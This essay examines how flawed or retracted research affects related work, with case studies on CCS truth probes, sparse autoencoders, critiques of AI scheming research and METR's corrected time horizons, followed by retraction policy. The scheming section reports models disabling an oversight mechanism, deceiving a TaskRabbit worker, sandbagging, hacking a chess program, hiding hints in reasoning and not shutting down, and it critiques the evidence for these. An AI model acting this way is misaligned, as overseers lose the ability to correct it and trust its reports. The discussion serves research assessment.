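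The proof doesn't show that training would produce such a probe, so the researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, ran experiments. They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to prompts about film reviews. The probes were meant to classify each review as positive or negative, but their accuracy fell to chance, 50%. Many of the CCS probes had instead learned to detect which word had been added.

In a more realistic test, the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that these probes may only have detected whether the word giving Alice's opinion matched the last word of the prompt. The test therefore shows that the probes failed to predict the review's opinion, but not that they detected a character's beliefs.

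Other researchers had already found parts of the problem. Farquhar and colleagues credit Scott Emmons with noticing that, in the original data, a standard statistical method that ignores consistency was 97% to 98% as effective as CCS. Fabien Roger had built several different accurate probes that all satisfied the formula.

Collin Burns, the original paper's first author, commented on a draft of the critique. He had already suggested an answer to this kind of objection in a December 2022 post. If a model contains only a few truth-like features, researchers could list them and pick out the one that represents the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that there are only a few, because a model that predicts internet text benefits from representing what many different people and groups believe.

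Farquhar and colleagues got accuracy similar to the original figures with ordinary prompts, but the explanation of why CCS works did not hold up. Without that explanation, there is little reason to trust CCS on questions whose answers nobody can check, which are the questions it was meant for.

At least some researchers kept working on the method. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) accepts that the most prominent feature left in the data may not be knowledge, and tries to fix this by changing how the data are normalised. This is a learning response because it addresses the specific defect.

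The critique did not discredit probing in general either. In 2025, a Google DeepMind team that included Rohin Shah, one of the critics of CCS, found that ordinary probes trained with labels could detect harmful requests almost perfectly. But these probes don't solve the original problem, because they depend on people knowing the right answers.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that learns to rebuild another model's internal activity from a large set of parts, called latents, using only a few at a time. Researchers hoped each latent would match a human-understandable concept, so they could read what the model was computing.

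Google DeepMind's interpretability team invested heavily in sparse autoencoders (SAEs). *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) described SAEs as an effective way to discover interpretable features and proposed a better version. An earlier Google DeepMind progress update listed scaling SAEs to larger models as one of the team's two main goals.

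In 2025, many of the same people reported disappointing results. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested whether SAEs help to detect harmful requests, including those disguised by jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). They trained probes on about 4,000 prompts and tested them on about 3,900 others from different datasets, with new jailbreaks.

An ordinary linear probe, which uses all of the model's activity at one layer, was almost perfect even on the new prompts. A probe using a single SAE latent could not fit the training data. A probe using about 20 latents did well on familiar prompts but clearly worse on the new ones. Retraining the SAEs on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

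The team made basic SAE research a lower priority and moved to other subjects, such as models deliberately trained to deceive. It also speculated that the field was "somewhat over invested" in SAEs. But SAEs had helped the team find accidental differences in its own data, such as prompts of one kind ending in brackets, and it said it might return to basic SAE research if someone made progress on the main problems.

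Smith and colleagues wrote that their own experiment would not have been enough to make them change course. They also relied on other groups' negative results and on the lack of convincing successes. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), one of the studies they cite, found that simple methods could match most of the apparent benefits of SAEs. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both studies, so it does not independently confirm Smith and colleagues' result.

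Kantamneni and Engels had also changed their minds. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, they describe their results as substantially more negative than those in a post from a few months earlier. SAEs had repeatedly looked promising until the researchers compared them with a stronger simple method. They had wanted SAEs to perform better, so they probably didn't reach their conclusion out of fear of being associated with the topic.

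Some readers of the Google DeepMind report defended SAEs. One objected that the comparison was unfair, because an ordinary probe learns directly from labels and can use information that the latents lose. This is a good reason to expect the ordinary probe to win on familiar prompts, as Smith and colleagues had. But they had hoped that a few meaningful latents would do better on new prompts, where accidental patterns in the training data no longer help, so the result on new prompts is more damaging.

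The same reader pointed out that a model's concepts may not match the human idea of harmful intent. An SAE could then describe the model correctly and still fail the test. Smith and colleagues had mentioned this possibility, and their experiment could not rule it out.

Another reply came from a researcher who had used SAEs to remove a classifier's reliance on gender without any data labelled by gender. They had always treated SAEs as an imperfect way to group a model's activity, and thought even a vague understanding of a model could be useful. People who had hoped for a complete and accurate account of a model's concepts had more reason to change their minds. The researcher also conceded that deleting certain words worked well in the gender task, which weakened the case for using SAEs there.

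Research on SAEs continued into 2026, but the results did not improve much. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested SAEs on artificial data with known features, and the SAEs recovered only 9% of them. Artificial data may not resemble a real model's activity, but knowing the true features avoids the objection about human concepts.

Google DeepMind's team seems to have changed its priorities because it learned from its results. It ran the experiments itself, explained its reasons and kept using the tool where it worked. A forum moderator selected the post for promotion and praised it for reporting negative results, so the team also seems to have gained some credit for its candour.

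The weakened result seems to have affected related methods in two ways. Smith and colleagues extended their pessimism to transcoders and crosscoders, similar tools that they had not tested. This may be reasonable, since the tools share many of the same weaknesses, but a reader who saw only the conclusion could abandon them without checking whether it applies. Linear probes looked better than before, and the team recommended them for monitoring AI systems with little computation. Biomedical researchers seem to have made a similar shift after retractions, turning to the older work that a retracted paper had cited.

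### Claims that AI systems scheme

An AI system is scheming if it covertly and strategically pursues goals that its developers did not intend. By 2025, several studies had reported signs of this. In one, models told to pursue a goal at all costs sometimes disabled an oversight mechanism when they learned their developers wanted something else.

Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, compared this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs, and her trainers were impressed when she signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. The psychologist Herbert Terrace later recorded and counted every sign made by another chimpanzee, Nim. He found that trainers had unconsciously prompted many of the signs, and that Nim's longest sequence of signs was mostly a repeated demand for an orange.

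Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute argue that much of the evidence on scheming was too weak to settle the question, though they do not claim that scheming is impossible or unlikely in future. They make four criticisms.

- Researchers rely on anecdotes. GPT-4 became famous for deceiving a worker on the website TaskRabbit into solving a test meant to keep out bots, but a researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and had operated the website for the model.
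- Many studies lack a suitable control. In a study of sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming, models gave wrong answers after researchers told them to. This may only show that models follow instructions.
- The theory is unclear. If a model has instructions both to finish its work and to shut down, failing to shut down may reflect confusion. A model with conflicting instructions about which dessert to recommend might waver in the same way, and nobody would find that alarming.
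- The language goes beyond the evidence. One paper uses the word "pretending" 137 times, although it is unclear what pretence means for a system that can play any role.

Summerfield and colleagues acknowledge that these criticisms do not apply equally to all the studies. For example, they accept that OpenAI's o3 model often hacked a chess program, because it tried to rewrite the position of the pieces in 74% of games. They object only to the study's broader definition of hacking, which also counted unexpected moves that might just have been bad.

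Their paper is also inconsistent about an experiment in which models used a hint to answer a question but often left the hint out of their written reasoning. It reports in one place that models mentioned the hint 20% to 30% of the time, and in another that they failed to mention it 20% to 30% of the time. If the models usually left it out, chance is a less convincing explanation, but the paper's question about what to compare the figure with still applies.

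Defenders of the research could answer that some of these experiments test what models can do, not what they tend to do. Showing that a model can sandbag on command is useful if someone might give that command. They could also argue that a model that ignores a shutdown instruction out of confusion is still a safety problem. But neither argument justifies describing the model as having a secret plan, so the criticism of that language still applies.

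The dispute is therefore mostly about what to infer from the behaviour researchers observed. Better experiments could narrow it, for instance by giving models the same conflicting instructions in a threatening story and in a harmless one. If the models behaved alike in both, the threatening story would add nothing to the evidence.

Summerfield and colleagues report that before the critique, more researchers had begun to use control conditions and statistics, and some had registered parts of their analysis in advance. The critique therefore can't have prompted these improvements. It is also unclear whether it changed how many people study scheming.

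A critique like this could produce both learning and stigma. Its advice about controls gives researchers specific ways to improve. But it also describes researchers who study scheming as a "tight-knit community" at risk of groupthink, which could make readers distrust a well-designed study because of who wrote it.

Funders withdrew entirely from ape language research after Terrace published his negative results, according to Summerfield and colleagues, who give no figures. Terrace's results bore directly on whether apes can learn language, so the funders may have had good reason to stop. To tell whether there was a spillover, we would need to know whether sound research on other kinds of ape communication also lost funding.

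### METR's corrected time horizons

METR's time horizon, one of the best-known measures of AI progress, is the length of task that an AI system can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Safety researchers use such estimates to judge how soon dangerous capabilities might arrive, so an error could affect their plans.

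To estimate a horizon, METR gives a model tasks of different lengths and fits a curve to its results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is how long the task takes a human, h is the time horizon and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%.

On 3 March 2026, METR noted in the public log for its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it had corrected a mistake. Alexander Barry of METR explained the mistake 17 days later in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). The analysis had penalized large values of β, the steepness of the curve relating a model's success rate to task length, which made the curves too flat. The strongest models can do most of the tasks in the collection, so their 50% point lies near the longest tasks, where there are few data. A flatter curve falls to 50%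 at a longer task length, so these models' horizons came out too long.

The correction reduced recent models' horizons by up to 20% and affected earlier models less. Claude Opus 4.6, then the leading model by this measure, had a corrected horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes. Barry does not say in the note who found the mistake, so it is unclear whether METR found it without outside help.

The published figures were wrong, but the main conclusion still held. METR had estimated a doubling every 131 days since 2023, so a 20% reduction is equivalent to about six weeks of progress. Barry also showed that other reasonable choices could change the estimates more than the mistake had.

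| Change to the analysis | Effect on the 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Correcting the mistake | Up to −20% for recent models |
| Fitting a different kind of curve | Up to −35% for recent models |
| Leaving out tasks that are publicly available | −40% for Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Allowing for errors in the estimated task lengths | Roughly −25% to −40% for Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Using a different selection of tasks | Often a factor of two in either direction |

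METR had disclosed several of these problems before the correction. In *Time horizon limitations* (2026), published in January, METR warned that the margin of error had usually been about a factor of two in each direction and was growing. A week later, METR expanded its task set from 170 to 228 tasks. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), 31 tasks in the new set were eight hours or longer, but METR had timed humans on only five of these and estimated the times for the rest. Unlike the March change, which corrected an error, this revision improved the method.

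Outside critics have raised more serious problems than the one METR corrected. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* argues that the tasks are unrealistic and that the group of people METR timed was too small and unrepresentative. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks took between one and four hours, the range in which the leading models progressed during 2025. It also argues that AI safety researchers rely on the graph far too much when they set priorities.

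People do not seem to have stopped using the measure after the correction. Two days later, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, used the figure of about 12 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). She concluded that her January forecasts had been much too cautious, but warned that the 95% range ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

Researchers outside METR reanalysed the data. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to test the assumption that each tenfold increase in task length adds the same difficulty for AI. The assumption fails because tasks that take a human 2 minutes are almost as difficult for AI systems as tasks that take 30 minutes. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

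ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty about how long humans take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could shift individual horizons by a factor of 2.3. In both reanalyses, researchers treated the measure as worth improving, as one would expect if the field were learning from its weaknesses instead of avoiding it.

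Other organisations also continued to work with METR. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 466* that METR and the research group Epoch AI released a test of long programming tasks in July 2026. Anthropic later gave METR extensive access to produce its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. These decisions depend on much more than one statistical mistake, so they are only weak evidence that METR's reputation was unharmed.

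Reporting the mistake openly may have helped, but a small error with a clear explanation might have done little harm anyway. The measure has since developed a larger problem because the best models are becoming too capable for its tasks. In May 2026, METR began warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The following month, it estimated 11.3 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol if attempts involving cheating counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026).

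METR responded by changing what it measures. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), included much longer and more open-ended tasks. In one task, models had to design new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). If researchers now rely less on the original time horizons, the most likely reason is that the tasks have become too easy, but citation counts alone would not distinguish that from a loss of trust after the correction.

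## What can limit the damage to sound work?

The most promising way to protect sound work, and one of the cheapest, is a retraction notice that makes clear what went wrong and which findings still stand. Related papers lost no citations after retractions that left the findings intact, so researchers seem willing to stay with a topic when they have no reason to doubt it. Faster decisions, replications and paid searches for errors may also help, but they cost more. Harsher penalties could backfire by giving people who know of an error a reason to keep quiet. Nobody seems to have tested how any of these measures affects related work, so the evidence for all of them is indirect.

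### Clearer notices

Azoulay and colleagues propose that journals and scientific societies adopt standard codes for the reasons behind retractions, so that readers don't have to guess how far a problem extends. The researchers think codes would also encourage authors to report problems, presumably because readers would be less likely to mistake an honest error for fraud. They expect some editors to object to formally judging the cause.

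Coding retractions by intent would help work related to an honest mistake that readers might otherwise take for fraud, but it could harm work related to a confirmed fraud, since related papers lost citations mainly after deception. It would be safer to code whether the findings still stand. Readers need to know this to decide what else to doubt, and editors can judge it without deciding whether anyone lied.

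Azoulay and colleagues had too little information to classify 42 of their 1,104 retractions. That is only 4%, but they also searched the web for explanations, which someone choosing references is unlikely to do.

People outside the journals already code the reasons for retractions. The Retraction Watch database has 111 codes, and Oppenlaender, who used it to compare ten publishers, still had 95 after merging similar ones. The three groups in the 2015 study (findings that stand, are in doubt or are void) would be more useful to a reader in a hurry. If databases passed on such a code, it could reach readers who never open the notice. NISO's standard already aims to improve how databases share information about retractions, according to eScholarship's *Corrections, Retractions, or Notes of Editorial Concern*.

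COPE asks for much of this information in its guidelines. The 2019 version says that notices should state who is retracting the paper and why, use factual language, and be free to read. COPE also advises against retraction if the main findings are reliable and a correction would be enough. COPE's *Retraction guidelines* (2025) add that the purpose of retraction is to correct the literature, "not to punish the authors". Retraction Watch reports that when a journal retracts a batch of papers, each notice should explain that the paper belongs to a group affected by the same manipulation.

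Publishers' practice varies widely, even though nine of the ten in Oppenlaender's study belong to COPE. Expressions of concern make up 27% of SAGE's entries in the database, but IEEE, a large engineering publisher, has only one expression of concern and more than 10,000 retractions. *Authorship of Retraction Notices* (2017) says that many notices deliberately hide who wrote them. Readers of such a notice can't give authors credit for reporting their own error.

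The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) follows the rules of the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE) for only 48 journals and describes its own threshold for retraction as "extremely high". Seven of the ten most common reasons for retraction never appear in its retraction record. ACM keeps removed papers in a "dark archive" that outsiders can't inspect, so they can't work out which other results might share a removed paper's fault. According to Retraction Watch, ACM has hired its first director of research integrity.

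### Protecting authors who did nothing wrong

UKRIO's *Guidance for researchers on retractions in academic journals* (2010), written with COPE, advises journals to say in the retraction notice if only some of the authors were responsible for the problem. But it also says innocent co-authors should not dissociate themselves from the paper, because most editors think authors share responsibility for it.

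Naming the culprit probably helps co-authors, but it may not help the culprit's collaborators on other papers, whom Hussinger and Pellens studied. It also requires someone to establish who did what, and a mistake could ruin an innocent person.

Under COPE's 2025 guidelines, when honest papers get caught up in a mass retraction, editors should offer the authors another review before publishing the retraction notices. This could directly protect sound work, but it adds reviewing when a journal may already have hundreds of suspect papers to handle.

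### Faster decisions

Retractions typically come about 2.4 years after publication, according to a Chinese newspaper's summary of *Nature*'s coverage of the National Academies' report (文, 2026, *NASEM敦促学术期刊更快纠正错误*). Nobody knows how much of this delay is due to journals, because they don't usually disclose when they learned of a problem. The report recommends that they disclose this date.

The National Academies suggest that editors assess a complaint within 4 weeks, publish a notice or be deciding the outcome by 12 weeks, and resolve most cases within 25 weeks. COPE sets no deadline because cases differ so much. Andrew Grey, one of the researchers who complained about Asemi's trials, told Retraction Watch that COPE's approach was "too vague" and that notices should appear within a few weeks of a decision.

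Fast retraction matters most for papers that would otherwise build on the bad result, because related papers that cited it lost especially many citations. But the average topic in the 2015 study had only one or two such papers, so faster retraction would spare few papers on the same narrow topic, though it would also help people outside that topic who use the result.

A quick interim warning could itself harm sound work if readers react to an expression of concern as they do to a retraction that leaves the findings in doubt. A warning after 12 weeks could then start the damage early, and the damage would last longer if the journal took years to decide.

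### Replacing the flawed paper

In a retraction with replacement, the journal retracts a flawed paper and publishes a corrected version in its place. Wikipedia's *Retraction in academic publishing* describes this as a way to keep authors from seeming dishonest when they made an unintentional mistake.

Replacing a retracted paper with a corrected version could also protect related work, because readers would learn of the error and the corrected result together and would have less time to speculate. This could work even if the correction reverses the conclusion. But it requires usable data, so it can't repair a fabricated experiment. Editors also have to organise another review, and later readers may not know which version an earlier author relied on. No study seems to have compared citations to related papers after replacements with those after ordinary retractions.

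### Checking related results

A retraction can raise doubts about whether related work is true, and replication addresses those doubts by testing the work again. A prompt replication might protect recent papers in the way that years of checking and use seem to protect older ones. For example, Broockman and Kalla's canvassing experiment provided new evidence on the topic soon after the retraction.

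In 2012, Daniel Kahneman proposed "replication rings" to restore confidence in a troubled topic. Azoulay and colleagues doubt that the rings would work, because researchers still active in the topic, who have already lost readers through someone else's mistake, would have to spend time repeating old experiments.

Replication won't always reassure people, either. Failed replications are common enough that checking a whole topic could well turn up more problems. Some checks end in another retraction. For example, researchers retracted their paper on multisensory learning after failed replications (Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026)). Researchers who then left the topic would at least have evidence about the work itself.

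It makes sense to first check the results that used the flawed one. There are usually few of these on the same topic, so checking them takes much less work than repeating everything.

### Paying people to look for errors

The ERROR project at the University of Bern pays specialists to look for mistakes in influential papers, with larger payments for serious ones. It reviews a paper only if the authors agree, so it probably attracts authors who are confident in their work. It may therefore find fewer errors than a random check would, and almost no fraud. A clean result could still reassure readers if a scandal later hit the same topic, but there seem to be no data on whether it does.

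The National Academies also want journals to look for errors instead of waiting for complaints, for example by auditing everything they have published or watching social media. The research ethicist C. K. Gunsalus called this advice sensible and useful, but warned that other parts of the report repeat familiar ideals that are hard to enforce.

Hussinger and Pellens describe a model by Lacetera and Zirulia in which readers have less reason to check papers when journals check more. None of the policies in that model eliminates fraud, and some can increase it. These results are theoretical, but they are a reason to measure how many errors a checking scheme finds before expanding it.

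### When penalties discourage disclosure

The first person to notice misconduct is often a colleague of the culprit. Hussinger and Pellens argue that penalties for associates discourage these colleagues from speaking up. One of their examples is the Center for Developmental Biology in Kobe, Japan. After two retractions for misconduct in 2014, the center changed directors and lost 40% of its budget, and half of its laboratories closed, merged or moved. They also cite a survey of 68 whistleblowers in US misconduct cases, most of whom reported harm to their careers, health or private lives.

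Suppose a collaborator expects to lose 9% of their citations if the misconduct becomes public. If the chance that someone else will expose it is 20%, the expected loss from staying silent is 1.8%, compared with 9% from reporting it. If the chance is 90%, the expected loss from staying silent is 8.1%, almost as much as from reporting. Fear of losing citations therefore discourages reporting most when nobody else is likely to discover the misconduct, which is when a report would be most valuable. Many people report misconduct for moral reasons anyway, and the evidence that collaborators lose citations is fairly weak, but fear of a loss could be enough to deter others.

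Hussinger and Pellens suggest that innocent collaborators should discuss their cases at conferences and that journals should give them space to do so. They base this on research into the stigma of mental illness, and acknowledge that trying to suppress a stigma can make it worse.

A proposal from July 2026 would make the penalties explicit. Zena (2026), in *An index to quantify scientific debt*, defines a "z-index" that adds up the impact factors of the journals in which a scientist's retracted papers appeared:

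z = IF₁ + IF₂ + … + IFₙ

A journal's impact factor is roughly the average number of citations each of its recent papers gets in a year. Zena suggests subtracting z from a scientist's h-index to get their net value. Every co-author gets the same z, and honest errors count the same as fraud.

Zena, who works on superconductivity, defends each choice. An honest error spreads false information just as fraud does. All co-authors benefit from a paper through the h-index, so they should share the debt, which would give them a reason to check each other's data. Authors might resist retraction more strongly, but Zena argues that they can't prevent it once the evidence of manipulation is clear, and notes that even Nobel laureates have had papers retracted.

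A refined version reduces the penalty for prompt retractions. Frances Arnold, who won the 2018 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, retracted a paper in *Science* eight months after publication because nobody could reproduce the results. The refinement lowers her z from 42 to about 10, which is small next to her h-index of 158. Zena also caps the weight for authors at 1, so the penalty for someone who discovers an error after ten years is no larger than the journal's impact factor.

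The discount and the cap don't solve the problem, because an undiscovered error carries no penalty. The table applies Arnold's figures to a hypothetical scientist with an h-index of 20 who has made an honest error in *Science*.

| What the scientist does | z | h-index minus z |
|---|---|---|
| Retracts the paper after 8 months | 10 | 10 |
| Retracts it after ten years | 42 | −22 |
| Keeps quiet, and nobody notices | 0 | 20 |

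Zena's examples of failed resistance mostly involve manipulated data that outsiders exposed, so they are weak evidence about honest errors that only the authors know about. Surveys suggest that scientists already keep most of those errors private. Before publication, the shared penalty encourages co-authors to check each other's work, but afterwards it gives all of them a reason to hide any errors they find.

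Zena applies the index to journals too. *Nature* has a z of 3,650 and an h-index of 1,495, which Zena considers a sign of accumulated debt. But a journal can keep its z low by refusing to retract bad papers. Ivan Oransky, co-founder of Retraction Watch, says in The Scientist's *Rising retraction rates* (2026) that the growing number of retractions is good because it means "the record is being cleaned up".

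Randy Schekman, who chaired the National Academies' committee, wants to lower the psychological barrier to correcting honest mistakes, but the z-index would raise it. An index that counted only proven misconduct would remove most of the penalty for admitting a mistake, though authors would then argue harder over how a journal describes their error.

### Steps for alignment researchers and their funders

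The following steps are inferences from other sciences and from the few well-documented alignment cases. No study has tested them in alignment research.

Authors can put a dated correction at the top of the page where the original result appeared, and keep the old figures visible so that people who used them can see what changed. If the work is also on arXiv, a forum or a company's website, each copy needs the correction. Posting these corrections takes little time and doesn't depend on a journal or conference.

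The correction should explain what still holds. Here is an invented example for a benchmark of 500 questions.

| Part of the correction | Example |
|---|---|
| Date and error | 3 May: 40 questions had the wrong answer marked as correct |
| Effect | The models' scores rise by 3 to 7 percentage points |
| What still holds | The order of the models is the same |
| What no longer holds | The claim that every model scores below 90% |
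| Who found it | A user of the benchmark, whose report the authors confirmed |
| Work that may need checking | Two papers that used the old scores to set a safety threshold |

The National Academies' statement about the faulty references in their own report describes the error and what still holds, explains that staff had added references after the main check, and describes a new check of every citation. It doesn't mention who noticed the problem. According to בליזובסקי (2026), in *האקדמיות בארה"ב*, the journal *Science* had found references that looked fabricated. A reader who had heard only that might have distrusted the whole report, so it was useful that the Academies addressed the suspicion directly.

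Listing the work that may need checking takes the most effort. Such a list could have helped readers of the studies that used OpenAI's 2020 formula for how far a model's behaviour shifts. A useful list separates papers that relied on the faulty number from those that only mention it. Otherwise it could cast suspicion on sound papers. For a popular benchmark, the list could be very long, and the benchmark's authors may have to ask users to identify themselves.

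Funders can ask applicants and grantees which of their claims relied on the error. If two of a funder's ten projects on a topic used the faulty benchmark scores, the funder could pay those two to rerun their analyses and leave the other eight alone. Asking is easy, but judging the answers takes technical knowledge, so a small foundation may need to pay an outside expert.

Funders could also promise not to hold a prompt, honest correction against an applicant. That would remove one reason to stay silent about errors, though it might make some people less careful. To limit this risk, funders could still consider repeated errors of the same kind and errors that the authors knew about but didn't report.
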